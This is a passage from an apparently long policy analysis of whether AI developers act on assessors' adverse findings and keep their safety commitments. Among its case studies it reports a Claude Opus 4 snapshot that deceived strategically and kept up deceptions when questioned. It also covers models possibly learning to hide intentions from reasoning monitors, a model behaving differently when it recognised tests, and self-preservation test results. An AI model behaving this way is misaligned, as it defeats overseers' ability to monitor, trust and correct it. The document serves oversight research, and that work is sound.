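Internal auditors could also check whether the developer was following its framework. Schuett stresses that a pause would be extremely costly, so the people involved have strong incentives to conclude that their safeguards are good enough. Auditors could attend the meetings where these people make that decision, interview them and read the documents. They could also receive complaints from whistleblowers. Schuett imagines an engineer who thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power, and a research lead who threatens to fire her if she says so. The engineer could tell the auditors, who could take the matter to the board without leaking sensitive information.

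*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes what an internal audit team would do. It distinguishes audits of the model itself, of the systems around it (such as monitoring and security) and of the company's governance, including whether the company keeps to its framework. Governance audits are the cheapest because they consist mostly of interviews and reading documents, but they can miss important problems. The credit agency Equifax, for example, had documented its risks and had a policy for handling incidents, yet in 2017 it left known vulnerabilities unpatched and attackers exploited them.

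For this reason Gomez and colleagues prefer to combine the three kinds of audit. They would also keep the head of internal audit inside the company and bring in outside specialists when needed. Permanent staff can keep checking whether a repair has worked, which the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had no chance to do.

When Schuett revised his paper in 2024, no leading developer appeared to have an internal audit team. In late 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone inside or outside the companies was checking compliance with safety frameworks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI may change this. Companies that sign it must make someone responsible for assessing how well they manage the most serious risks, and must report the results to the board or an equivalent body.

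A promise does not remove the limits of internal audit. Schuett acknowledges that executives often find informal ways to influence a team that is independent on paper. Boards can also be weaker than they look. In 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, reportedly because they felt he had withheld information from them. After criticism from inside the company and a public outcry, Altman returned and several directors resigned. Many details remain disputed, but the affair suggests that staff and public opinion can protect an executive from the board as well as restrain him.

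### A model with invented numbers

A simple inequality brings the two routes together. It is an illustration and not an estimate of anything. Suppose a developer complies with an adverse finding if

*C* < *q*(*R*₀ + *R*₁) + *I* + *eL*

Here *C* is the cost of complying, such as revenue lost through a delay. The right side is the expected cost of ignoring the finding. *q* is the chance that the public learns the developer ignored it. The developer would then lose *R*₀ even if it had made no promise, and a further *R*₁, the audience cost, if it had broken one. *I* is the internal cost, meaning trouble with directors and staff. *e* is the chance that a regulator or court enforces the promise, and *L* is the penalty.

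We set *I* and *eL* to zero for now, and let *R*₀ = 50 and *R*₁ = 100. If complying costs 40 and the chance of exposure is 0.6, ignoring the finding costs 0.6 × 50 = 30 without a promise and 0.6 × 150 = 90 with one. The developer therefore complies only if it has made a promise. The table shows how easily this result can change.

| Situation | Cost of complying | Cost of ignoring, no promise | Cost of ignoring, with promise | Does the promise change the decision? |
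|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure is likely (*q* = 0.6) | 40 | 30 | 90 | Yes |
| Exposure is unlikely (*q* = 0.2) | 40 | 10 | 30 | No, the developer ignores the finding either way |
| Complying is cheap (*q* = 0.6) | 25 | 30 | 90 | No, the developer complies either way |
| The developer can first rewrite the promise for 5 (*q* = 0.6) | 40 | 30 | 35 | No, it rewrites the promise and ignores the finding |

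With a compliance cost of 40, the promise changes what the developer does only if the chance of exposure, *q*, is between about 0.27 and 0.8. Below that range the developer ignores the finding with or without the promise, and above it the developer complies either way. Because the audience cost is multiplied by *q*, the promise adds more to the cost of ignoring the finding as exposure becomes more likely. It adds 20 when *q* is 0.2 and 60 when *q* is 0.6. Better access for assessors and stronger publication rights would therefore make the same promise more effective, up to the point where the developer would comply without it.

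In the last row, the developer pays 5 to rewrite the promise and then risks only the ordinary loss of 30. Complying would cost 40, so rewriting is cheaper unless it costs more than 10. It might cost that much if the developer must publish every change or persuade a reluctant board to approve it, but not if the developer can quietly edit a web page.

The institutional route can make up for a low chance of exposure. At *q* = 0.2, the developer with a promise is 10 short of the point where it would comply. If the promise also causes internal trouble worth more than 10, because staff can now cite a written rule, the developer complies even though the public would probably never have found out. But staff may object to a dangerous release without any promise to cite, so only the extra trouble counts as an effect of the promise. If they would have caused trouble worth 35 anyway, the developer's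 cost of ignoring the finding would have been 45 without the promise, and it would still have complied.

A promise can also lower *C*, the cost of complying. AI Lab Watch suggests that a developer could commit to a costly measure provided all the leading developers do the same. Much of the cost of a delay comes from falling behind rivals, so such an agreement might reduce *C* from 40 to 25. At *q* = 0.6, the developer would then comply even if nobody punished it for breaking its word.

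Real companies don't decide this way, because executives rarely know any of these quantities and may disagree about all of them. The model also treats the developer as a single decision-maker, but the institutional route works only because a developer has several.

### Objections

Hardly anyone reads safety frameworks, so most customers have probably never heard of a developer's promises and will not punish it for breaking them. *R*₁ could then be close to zero, but a few attentive readers may be enough to raise it, because a journalist who learns of an ignored finding can look up what the company promised. The institutional route requires only that directors and employees know the rules. *R*₁ is most likely to be close to zero for obscure technical findings, which few journalists would pursue and few customers would understand.

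Vague wording is a problem even when people do read the framework. Schelling observed that a commitment loses value if the audience can't tell exactly what would count as keeping it. He added that anyone who backs down needs an excuse, preferably a new interpretation of the original promise. Frameworks often leave room for such reinterpretation. Homewood and colleagues quote a line from Anthropic's 2025 policy saying that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions. Because of the word "may", Anthropic would comply with that line whether or not it sought any input.

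Homewood and colleagues suggest turning each promise into yes-or-no checks. If a company promises that its safety case (its argument that a model is safe enough) will remain accurate after release, a reviewer could ask whether two named people are monitoring it and someone reviews the threats every quarter. This would help, although the company would normally write or commission the checks itself. Schelling's essay also suggests a different remedy. He thought it was easier to commit firmly to a principle than to a wage of exactly $2.07½, because some nearby figure would do almost as well. A developer that promises to answer every adverse finding in writing has less room to adjust its promise than one that commits to a precise capability threshold.

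A promise to fix what assessors find may also lead the developer to narrow the audit. Each finding would oblige it to fix the problem or break its promise, so it has a reason to limit what they can find. It could show them only organisation charts and board minutes, the sources in the cheapest package that Homewood and colleagues describe. They acknowledge that a reviewer with nothing else may miss gaps in compliance. A company's lawyers may also favour a narrow audit, because a review showing that the company knew of a danger and did nothing could help to prove negligence in court.

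Suppose the developer in the model responds to its promise by tightening confidentiality until the chance of exposure falls from 0.6 to 0.2. The cost of ignoring a finding is then 0.2 × 150 = 30, the same as before the promise. The true result could be worse, because a narrow audit may miss a fault that the developer might have fixed willingly. One reply is that a developer can also promise the audit's scope before anyone knows what the assessors will find, so that narrowing it later would itself be a breach. That works only if outsiders can see the audit's terms, which developers usually negotiate in private, so this objection is the hardest one here to answer.

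The selection objection is that careful developers may be more willing to make promises. It concerns the evidence more than the theory. Suppose two developers each face a 0.6 chance of exposure. Complying costs the careful one 25, because it has budgeted time for repairs. It has little to lose by promising, since it expects to comply anyway, and it complies when a finding arrives. Complying would cost the other developer 40, so it makes no promise and ignores the finding. An observer who compared the two would conclude that promises work, even though the careful developer would have complied without one. A promise would have changed only the other developer's decision.

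Even then, promises may help outsiders identify the careful developers. Fearon argued that audience costs similarly help leaders learn what an opponent really wants. But identifying the careful developers does not make any developer more careful.

There are two replies. Some developers promise because governments or competitors pressure them, as may have happened when sixteen companies signed up together at the Seoul summit, and a group like that is likely to include less careful developers. More importantly, a careful developer may not stay careful. If competition raises its cost of complying from 25 to 40, a promise that had made no difference begins to matter. Elster had this situation in mind when he wrote about people protecting themselves against changes in their preferences. The most informative cases are therefore those in which a developer made a promise when the cost of complying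 was low and later received a finding for which it was high.

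## What have developers done with adverse findings so far?

Anthropic and OpenAI have acted, at least partly, on the best-documented adverse findings about their models and tests. But most of the changes were quick or easy to make, and outsiders checked few of them thoroughly. Only one of these cases involved an assessor advising against deploying a model, and the developer then released a later version without results from the same tests.

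### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early snapshot (a copy saved partway through training) for sabotage and deception. According to Apollo's summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model Apollo had studied, and it sometimes kept up a deception when questioned. Apollo did not think the snapshot was capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way. But when deception would help the model reach its goal, it deceived so often that Apollo advised against deploying it "either internally or externally".

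Anthropic's policy at the time required tests for dangerous abilities in three areas: weapons of mass destruction, hacking and autonomous work. Anthropic gave Opus 4 stricter safeguards than earlier models because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make such weapons. Deception was not one of these areas, and Apollo's work was part of a broader assessment of the model's behaviour that Anthropic was piloting. The company could therefore reject Apollo's advice without breaking its policy.

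Anthropic thought a different fault explained most, but not all, of Apollo's results. The snapshot obeyed harmful system prompts far too readily. System prompts are the standing instructions that a business gives a model before users talk to it, and most of Apollo's tests included an instruction to pursue some goal "at any cost". While investigating the fault, Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only training dataset that contained harmful system prompts. Restoring the data was not enough, so Anthropic also changed the training in several other ways. In one set of Anthropic's own tests, early snapshots agreed to deceive and harm users in almost every case, while the final version did so about as rarely as earlier Claude models.

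Anthropic also pointed out that parts of Apollo's tests were artificial, which made the absolute level of risk hard to judge. It still called the increase over its previous model "highly concerning".

Nobody outside Anthropic confirmed that the repair had worked. Anthropic acknowledged that it had no results from Apollo's tests for the version it released. Based on similar scenarios in its own automated tests, it believed that the final model behaved "roughly in line with other deployed models". In its separate tests of self-preservation, the final model rarely took extreme actions, but it did so more often than earlier models. Both statements may be true, since the scenarios differed, but outsiders can't tell whether Apollo would have withdrawn its advice.

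Anthropic's safety commitment probably made little difference here, because its policy did not cover the behaviour that worried Apollo. Anthropic's staff had already seen much the same behaviour, so they might have made the same fixes without Apollo. The company also had a commercial reason to act, because a model that follows almost any harmful instruction is a liability to the businesses that use it.

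### METR's 17 recommendations on gpt-oss

OpenAI's response to the reviewers of gpt-oss is easier to measure because one of them, METR, tracked its own recommendations. METR made 17 and marked 6 as highly urgent. OpenAI required each recommendation to bear on catastrophic risk, to either improve how OpenAI drew out the model's dangerous abilities or add a test, and to be feasible within 14 business days with data OpenAI could obtain. These limits excluded any fault that would have taken two months to fix, so the 17 include only recommendations that OpenAI could have adopted fairly easily. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the model's weights.

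In its framework, OpenAI committed to finding out whether a model had reached "High" capability. It did not commit to adopting reviewers' recommendations, and it left itself room to use "holistic judgment" in deciding whether a model had crossed a threshold.

OpenAI counted nine of the recommendations as adopted, but METR's figures add up to eight. OpenAI may have included the one urgent item that METR classified as partially addressed.

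| Type of recommendation | Urgent items adopted | Other items adopted | All items adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing out the model's abilities | 4 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 5 of 7 |
| Additional tests | 1 of 1 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| Safeguards | None made | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| Total | 5 of 6 | 3 of 11 | 8 of 17 |

OpenAI adopted 83% of METR's urgent recommendations but only 27% of the others. It may have followed METR's priorities, or the urgent items may have been easier to carry out. One urgent item only required OpenAI to explain its assumptions about an attacker's money, skill and data. In another, METR asked for graphs showing how the model's results on biology and hacking tests changed when it used more computing power to answer. OpenAI published such graphs for one test, and METR counted the item as implemented.

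Two of the urgent items concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can spot errors in biology laboratory procedures. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten the expert baseline on all of the four biology tests except ProtocolQA, so METR thought that results on this test might determine whether a model counted as "High". OpenAI added training data that resembled the test more closely. It also switched to a corrected version of the test, because an earlier one had overstated what models could do, and retested all the models. The correction made the models look less dangerous, so OpenAI presumably had little reason to resist it.

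The unresolved urgent item was a request for clear criteria for the "High" level. OpenAI replied that it used a holistic process based on test results, likely threats, available safeguards and other factors. When METR raised the matter again after OpenAI published its results, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning thresholds set before the tests. It did not disclose the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

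Outsiders need these criteria to check whether OpenAI is following its framework. If OpenAI promises special safeguards for a "High" model but doesn't say what score makes a model "High", even an assessor who thinks the tests are excellent can't tell whether OpenAI drew the right conclusion from them. As a compromise, METR suggested that developers share their current thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before each round of tests. This would have restricted OpenAI's later decisions much more than publishing another graph would.

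METR checked OpenAI's changes by reading the published paper and did not repeat the experiments, so it could confirm that OpenAI reported the new data and analyses, but not that the results were correct. OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication, and at its request METR removed a reference to an unpublished draft from the passage on the unresolved criteria.

OpenAI's framework mattered because METR could hardly have asked for the criteria for "High" if OpenAI had never announced that level. But the framework's wording about holistic judgment also let OpenAI refuse the request without breaking its promise. The items OpenAI adopted are weaker evidence that the framework had an effect, since OpenAI had its own reasons for wanting a sound test.

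### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has also reviewed several reports in which Anthropic argued that its models posed little risk. It graded each objection as minor, significant or critical, using "critical" for objections severe enough to make it significantly disagree with a report's main conclusion. METR raised no critical objections in its reviews between October 2025 and May 2026, but its criticism of the evidence became harsher.

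The earliest case is METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR agreed that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. One of its doubts was about the models' written reasoning, which Anthropic monitored for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing such intentions down, the model may learn to leave them out and still act on them. Anthropic first told METR that training had involved a negligible amount of this pressure. When METR asked for details, Anthropic found evidence that the amount might not have been negligible.

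METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR again accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low, but it suspected that the model could tell when Anthropic was testing it and behave differently. It also thought Anthropic had presented too little evidence of what the model could not do.

In May 2026 METR published its most critical assessment, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued, mainly from a survey of 16 employees, that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research in key fields and was not very close to doing so. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance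 at 1% would have chosen the same answer as one who put it at 49%.

Five of the 16 employees initially chose a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR also objected that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it, for example if people still chose the direction while AI did all the engineering and experiments.

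METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it found Anthropic's evidence "inadequate to establish" this and said it would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. It agreed because of its own evaluations and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of science. The evidence from public use was not available before the release.

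Anthropic had promised little about such reviews. It described the 2025 report as practice for obligations it might take on later. In its February 2026 policy, it committed to publishing regular Risk Reports but promised only to "work towards a practice of" seeking outside review of them, a phrase that thezvi singled out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The policy did not require Anthropic to revise a report that a reviewer had criticised.

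Anthropic revised its drafts in 2025 after METR commented on them, and the number of significant objections fell from 6 to 3 and minor ones from 17 to 9. Some of the remaining objections were new, so Anthropic had resolved more than the net decrease. It rewrote the passages on training pressure and later published information about how it had handled the problem in several models. It also acknowledged that METR's questions had revealed internal miscommunication on the subject, and that working with METR had sped up some changes in its practices. A company has little reason to invent such an admission, so it is good evidence that the review changed what Anthropic did.

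On February 25, 2026, METR sent Anthropic a draft review of the sabotage report, and it received a revised report six days later. The revision resolved two significant and six minor objections, mostly about gaps or unclear steps in the written argument. Six significant objections remained that rewriting alone could not have resolved, because METR wanted experiments on whether the model recognised tests and a more rigorous way of ruling out dangerous abilities than a staff survey. METR also recommended that Anthropic extend automatic monitoring of its programming tool, Claude Code, from about 10% of use to nearly all of it.

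After its May review, METR expected even smaller changes. Anthropic was to clarify that one employee had not directly answered the survey question and to describe the hypothetical tool improvements as "modest". Because of these expected changes, METR dropped one of its five significant objections and one of its four minor ones. The changes would not alter the survey's format or supply the missing argument about partial automation.

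In its next Risk Report, in August, Anthropic estimated that Claude had made the company's research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This is closer to the evidence METR had asked for, though Anthropic's policy made the pace of progress relevant regardless of METR's request. The Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its new power to demand an outside review of the report, but METR reviewed part of it in November and questioned whether Anthropic's models had already crossed a threshold.

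METR checked Anthropic's reports more thoroughly than the practices behind them. It read the revised text in 2025 and in March 2026, but in May it relied on changes it expected Anthropic to make. In 2025 it tried to test Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but it managed only one interview, which found no substantial inconsistencies. It could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into each new model.

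Anthropic's promises mattered mostly at an early stage, when they led the company to write reports that METR could criticise. Anthropic wrote the 2025 report with future obligations in mind and the February 2026 Risk Report under its new policy. The promises explain its response to the criticism less well. METR was going to publish its objections alongside a report that Anthropic wanted people to believe, which was reason enough to correct the errors that were easy to fix.

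### Security flaws at OpenAI

In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a user's computer or online. CAISI found two previously unknown flaws. It first thought attackers could not exploit them, but further analysis proved that they could, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). OpenAI had a voluntary agreement with CAISI that covered joint testing. OpenAI's safety framework covers dangerous capabilities, not ordinary product security, so it probably did not apply to these flaws.

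OpenAI reported that it fixed both flaws within one business day, but it did not say whether CAISI checked the repair. The promise probably made no difference to the fix, since complying took little effort and almost any software company would quickly repair a flaw that exposed its customers to attack. The agreement may have mattered more because it brought CAISI in to look for flaws.

OpenAI's work with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a better test of its framework, because it concerned safeguards against biological misuse, one of the dangers the framework covers. From May 2025 the institute attacked prototypes of the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again. The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, some of which led OpenAI to fix the product, change its enforcement or further train its automatic filters. OpenAI did not claim to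 have fixed everything, but it reported that the institute judged the safeguards to have become substantially stronger. Anthropic did not have Apollo test successive versions of Opus 4 in this way.

OpenAI's framework plausibly contributed here, because it made release depend on adequate safeguards. Without the framework, OpenAI would still have wanted to keep its products from helping people make biological weapons, but it might have accepted weaker safeguards or tested them for less time.

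METR and Redwood Research also reported faults in OpenAI's internal monitoring in October 2026. OpenAI said it had fixed the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

### Gender Shades and the effect of publicity

Technology companies sometimes fix faults that they never promised to fix. In February 2018 the Gender Shades audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, maker of Face++, that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The auditors used pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and found that all three products made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. They named the companies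 when they published the results.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, examined whether this had any effect. In August 2018, they retested the three named companies' products on the same photographs and added products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. The table gives the share of faces each product got wrong.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Darker-skinned women, first audit | Darker-skinned women, August 2018 | All faces, August 2018 |
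|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The auditors measured the improvement themselves, so this is verified compliance. No company had a safety framework in 2018, and none of the five is known to have promised to act on such outside tests.

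The comparison suggests that publicity alone can make companies act, but it involves only five companies, and the auditors did not choose at random which ones to name. Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier scores for Amazon or Kairos, whose products may also have been improving. The named companies knew which photographs the auditors had used and could have adjusted their products to do well on them. Some may already have been working on new versions.

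Later events are even harder to attribute to the audits. Amazon disputed the follow-up when it appeared. In June 2020, during protests over police killings in the United States, Amazon suspended police use of its face-recognition service for a year, and IBM left the general face-recognition business.

Gender Shades is a reason not to assume, in the AI cases, that a developer with no safety commitments would ignore every adverse finding. Bad publicity was apparently enough to make three companies act in 2018. However, Buolamwini and her colleagues had an advantage over METR and Apollo because they could test products that were already on sale and publish the results without the companies' permission.

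### What the record leaves out

Developers had a say in which findings became public, so the known AI cases are not a representative sample. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's 2026 reviews, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account of gpt-oss. OpenAI itself made the CAISI findings public, in an article about how well the collaboration had worked. If a developer ignored a finding and stopped the assessor from publishing it, the case would be missing from this sample.

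An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose assessors make 100 adverse findings and developers act on 50 of them. If 40 of those 50 become public, but only 10 of the 50 ignored ones do, the public will know of 50 findings and see compliance in 40. The apparent rate of compliance is 80%, but the true rate is 50%. In general, the apparent rate is

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

where *p* is the true rate, *a* is the chance that a finding becomes public if the developer acts on it, and *b* is the chance that it becomes public if the developer ignores it. The apparent rate is too high whenever *a* is greater than *b*.

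The same bias can make promises look effective when they are not. A developer that has made a promise loses more if the public finds out that it ignored a finding, so it has more reason to hide one. Suppose it acts on 50 findings in 100, like everyone else, and 40 of those become public, but only 5 of the ignored ones do. Its apparent rate is then 40 in 45, or 89%. An observer would credit the promise with a gain of nine percentage points, even though its only effect was that the developer hid more of the findings it ignored.

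Some of the bias may be in the other direction, because developers also fix faults without announcing it, and nobody counts those fixes either. Anthropic published Apollo's advice against deployment and did not veto METR's harshest review, which makes it look worse than a company that invites no assessors. These cases don't include Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, so they don't show whether those companies have handled adverse findings better or worse than Anthropic and OpenAI.

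Assessors' own publications don't solve the problem. METR lists 15 evaluations of AI models since 2023, 12 of them in partnership with developers. It accepts no payment for this work, so it has no fee to lose by criticising a company, but it depends on companies for much of its access. The list also can't include anything METR wasn't free to publish.

The biggest gap in the evidence is that no published case has an assessor rejecting a finished model shortly before a launch that the developer badly wanted. METR never disagreed with Anthropic's main conclusion in its reviews up to May 2026, and Apollo's advice concerned a snapshot that Anthropic was still training. Companies have stopped or delayed releases after their own tests, but those decisions did not involve an outsider's finding. The table lists the known cases, which may not be typical.

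| Finding | Relevant promise | Response | Outside check | Did the promise plausibly matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo advised against deploying an early Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Tests for other dangers; no duty to follow advice | Anthropic changed the training and released a later version | No results from Apollo's tests on the released version | Probably little |
| METR made 17 recommendations on gpt-oss tests (2025) | To determine whether a model is "High" | OpenAI adopted 8 by METR's count, 9 by its own; it did not publish criteria for "High" | METR read the published paper | It gave METR grounds to ask for criteria, but its wording let OpenAI refuse |
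| METR doubted parts of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report (2025) | None; practice for possible later duties | Anthropic corrected a claim about training, revised the report and changed some practices | METR read the revision and interviewed one employee | Mainly by prompting the report |
| METR found weak arguments in the Opus 4.6 sabotage report (2026) | No duty to revise | Anthropic resolved 2 significant and 6 minor objections | METR read the revision | Little sign of it |
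| METR found the evidence on automated research inadequate (2026) | To publish Risk Reports and work towards outside review | METR expected changes that would resolve 2 of its 9 objections | METR assessed expected changes | Mainly by prompting the report |
| CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent (2025) | A voluntary testing agreement | OpenAI reported a fix within one business day | None reported | Unlikely for the fix |
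| UK AISI found weaknesses in OpenAI's biological safeguards (2025) | To have adequate safeguards before release | OpenAI strengthened them repeatedly | UK AISI tested successive versions | Plausibly |
| METR and Redwood found faults in OpenAI's monitoring (2026) | No specific promise known | OpenAI reported fixing those that affected production safeguards | Not verified by the reviewers | Unknown |
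| Gender Shades found high error rates in face analysis (2018) | None known | Three named companies released better versions | Raji and Buolamwini retested them | No promise to matter |

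## Do the promises hold when keeping them is costly?

Developers could act on most of the known adverse findings with little sacrifice, so these cases provide little evidence of how a developer behaves when keeping a promise requires a large one. Promises unrelated to audits, including one that Anthropic gave up in February 2026, provide better evidence.

### Sixteen companies, one set of promises

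Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the seven companies that made commitments in July 2023, eight that joined that September and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether outsiders test the company's models or whether only staff who need the model weights can access them. A company earned a point for an indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had met it. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest.

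The average was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places and averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. But the July group consisted of the six Forum members and Inflection, a start-up that scored 37%, so the scores give little reason to think that signing early made a company more diligent.

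All 16 companies had made essentially the same promises, so the promises can't explain why OpenAI scored six times as high as Apple. Apple had less time to keep them, but the September group had over 15 months and still did much worse than the Forum members. Self-interest explains some of the variation between indicators. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps sell the models, but only five reported safety evaluations, and eight showed that outsiders had tested their models for dangers.

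The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and 11 companies on zero. (One of the study's tables gives Palantir full marks instead of zero, which would leave 10 companies on zero and raise the average to 23%.) A zero here means that the researchers found no public document good enough to earn the point, which doesn't prove that the company broke its promise. The companies had promised to secure their weights, not to publish how they did it, and a detailed description could help a thief. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged them to publish anything, so missing documentation is good evidence of a breach only for that commitment.

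Some scores are too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, in many cases because they made no models that produce either. Wang and colleagues also gave companies credit for good steps that their other actions undercut. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect. The 53% is best understood as a measure of how much evidence companies could show of acting on their promises. None of the 30 indicators covers what a company did after an outsider found a fault.

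The study's evidence stops in December 2024, and the newer comparison by Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written in their frameworks, not what they did. In the following months, Google and OpenAI delayed or omitted documentation on the one subject where they had promised to publish. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI launched its "deep research" agent in February and took about as long to publish the system card. In April it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that this was not a frontier model.

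OpenAI's excuse for GPT-4.1 had some basis, because the companies that signed in July 2023 had promised reports only on models more powerful than the best then available. Google's was weaker, since calling a release experimental doesn't change what the model can do for the people already using it. Writing a model card is cheap compared with training a model, but holding a launch until the card is ready can mean losing weeks in a race with other developers, and neither company was willing to wait.

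### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic had promised since 2023 not to train or deploy models unless it had adequate safeguards. The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) removed that promise when it took effect on February 24. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally".

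The gap between what Anthropic recommends for all developers and what it promises to do itself is widest for models that could dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that even a leading state could not steal the weights, and that the developer's own staff, including its chief executive, could not misuse the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promised ambitious security projects, comprehensive logs of its AI development and outside review of its Risk Reports. It did not guarantee that these measures would be enough or promise to stop if they were not.

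Anthropic had already narrowed a security commitment shortly before it had to meet it. In May 2025, just over a week before it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, it amended a footnote on which attackers its security had to withstand. The footnote had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, so Anthropic no longer had to be able to stop a skilled employee from stealing the model's weights. Anthropic called the revision minor. It may have been realistic, but it made the standard easier to meet.

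The 2026 change was much larger, and Anthropic made it before the pledge had required it to pause. The company feared having to stop while less careful developers went ahead, and wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for. In a TIME interview quoted by Futurism, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave as a reason that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone". According to Semafor, a board member contrasted the new approach with "tying [ourselves] to the mast", the image that Elster used.

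### Karnofsky's defence and his critics

Holden Karnofsky, who led the redesign at Anthropic, had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023. He thought the pledge had begun to do harm. The old policy's highest levels seemed to require security that would defeat state-backed hackers, and he saw no way to build that in the time available without halting development, possibly for years. He argued that a halt by Anthropic alone would encourage its rivals and convince nobody else. Developers may spend a long time unable to show whether their models are safe or dangerous. Anthropic had been in that position since May 2025, when it could no longer rule out that its models would help someone make a weapon. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

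Karnofsky also said that the pledge put Anthropic's staff under strong pressure to conclude that a model had not crossed one of the upper thresholds, because the policy would otherwise require a pause or slowdown that could badly damage the company. He didn't think they had made any unreasonable decisions as a result, though he is not a neutral judge of that.

The same pressure would apply to an assessor's finding. An assessor who concluded under the old pledge that a model was over the threshold would in effect have been asking Anthropic to stop work, perhaps for years. Anthropic can accept that finding under the new policy and carry on. A demanding promise can therefore give a developer a reason to dispute a finding it would otherwise have accepted.

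Karnofsky nevertheless credited the old policy with one clear success. He believed that Anthropic's models would not have become so hard to trick into helping with weapons without a very similar policy. Besides good research, this required product teams to run filters on live traffic and keep them fast and cheap, and other staff to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked. Many of these people had other priorities, and a written goal backed by the leadership got them to cooperate. When someone proposed weakening a safeguard, colleagues pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next public report.

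This is the most direct testimony so far that a promise changed what a developer did. The man who gave it has a stake in such policies, but he was arguing for a weaker one at the time and said he was unsure whether the result had been worth the effort. He also thought the policy had worked mostly through embarrassment and internal friction rather than the threat of a pause. If he is right, Anthropic could drop the threat and keep much of the benefit.

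*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, gave the change qualified support. It argued that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow in practice. Whether the change does good overall would depend on how Anthropic carried it out and how other companies reacted.

Futurism suggested that Anthropic might be following rivals that had abandoned their founding ideals. One reader of Karnofsky's defence had expected Anthropic to weaken its promises all along, and was more troubled that he seemed to disclaim responsibility for the lack of regulation. Other people asked why Anthropic hadn't waited before giving up its pledge. The old policy already stated that the company might relax its safeguards if other developers did not adopt similar ones. METR's original proposal would have required a developer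 using such an exception to tell its staff, its board and governments that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic could have kept the pledge until it needed the exception and then made that announcement.

Karnofsky answered that staff couldn't work to two incompatible plans in the meantime, and that the announcement would alarm nobody. He may be right about the public, but the announcement would have given directors, regulators and assessors a definite date on which Anthropic admitted to running a risk it had once promised not to run. By changing the policy early, Anthropic avoided ever having to make that admission under the old rules. Karnofsky says the change was laborious and took about a year, so rewriting a promise can evidently take a developer a lot of work and still be much less of a burden than keeping it.

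### Promises that depend on competitors
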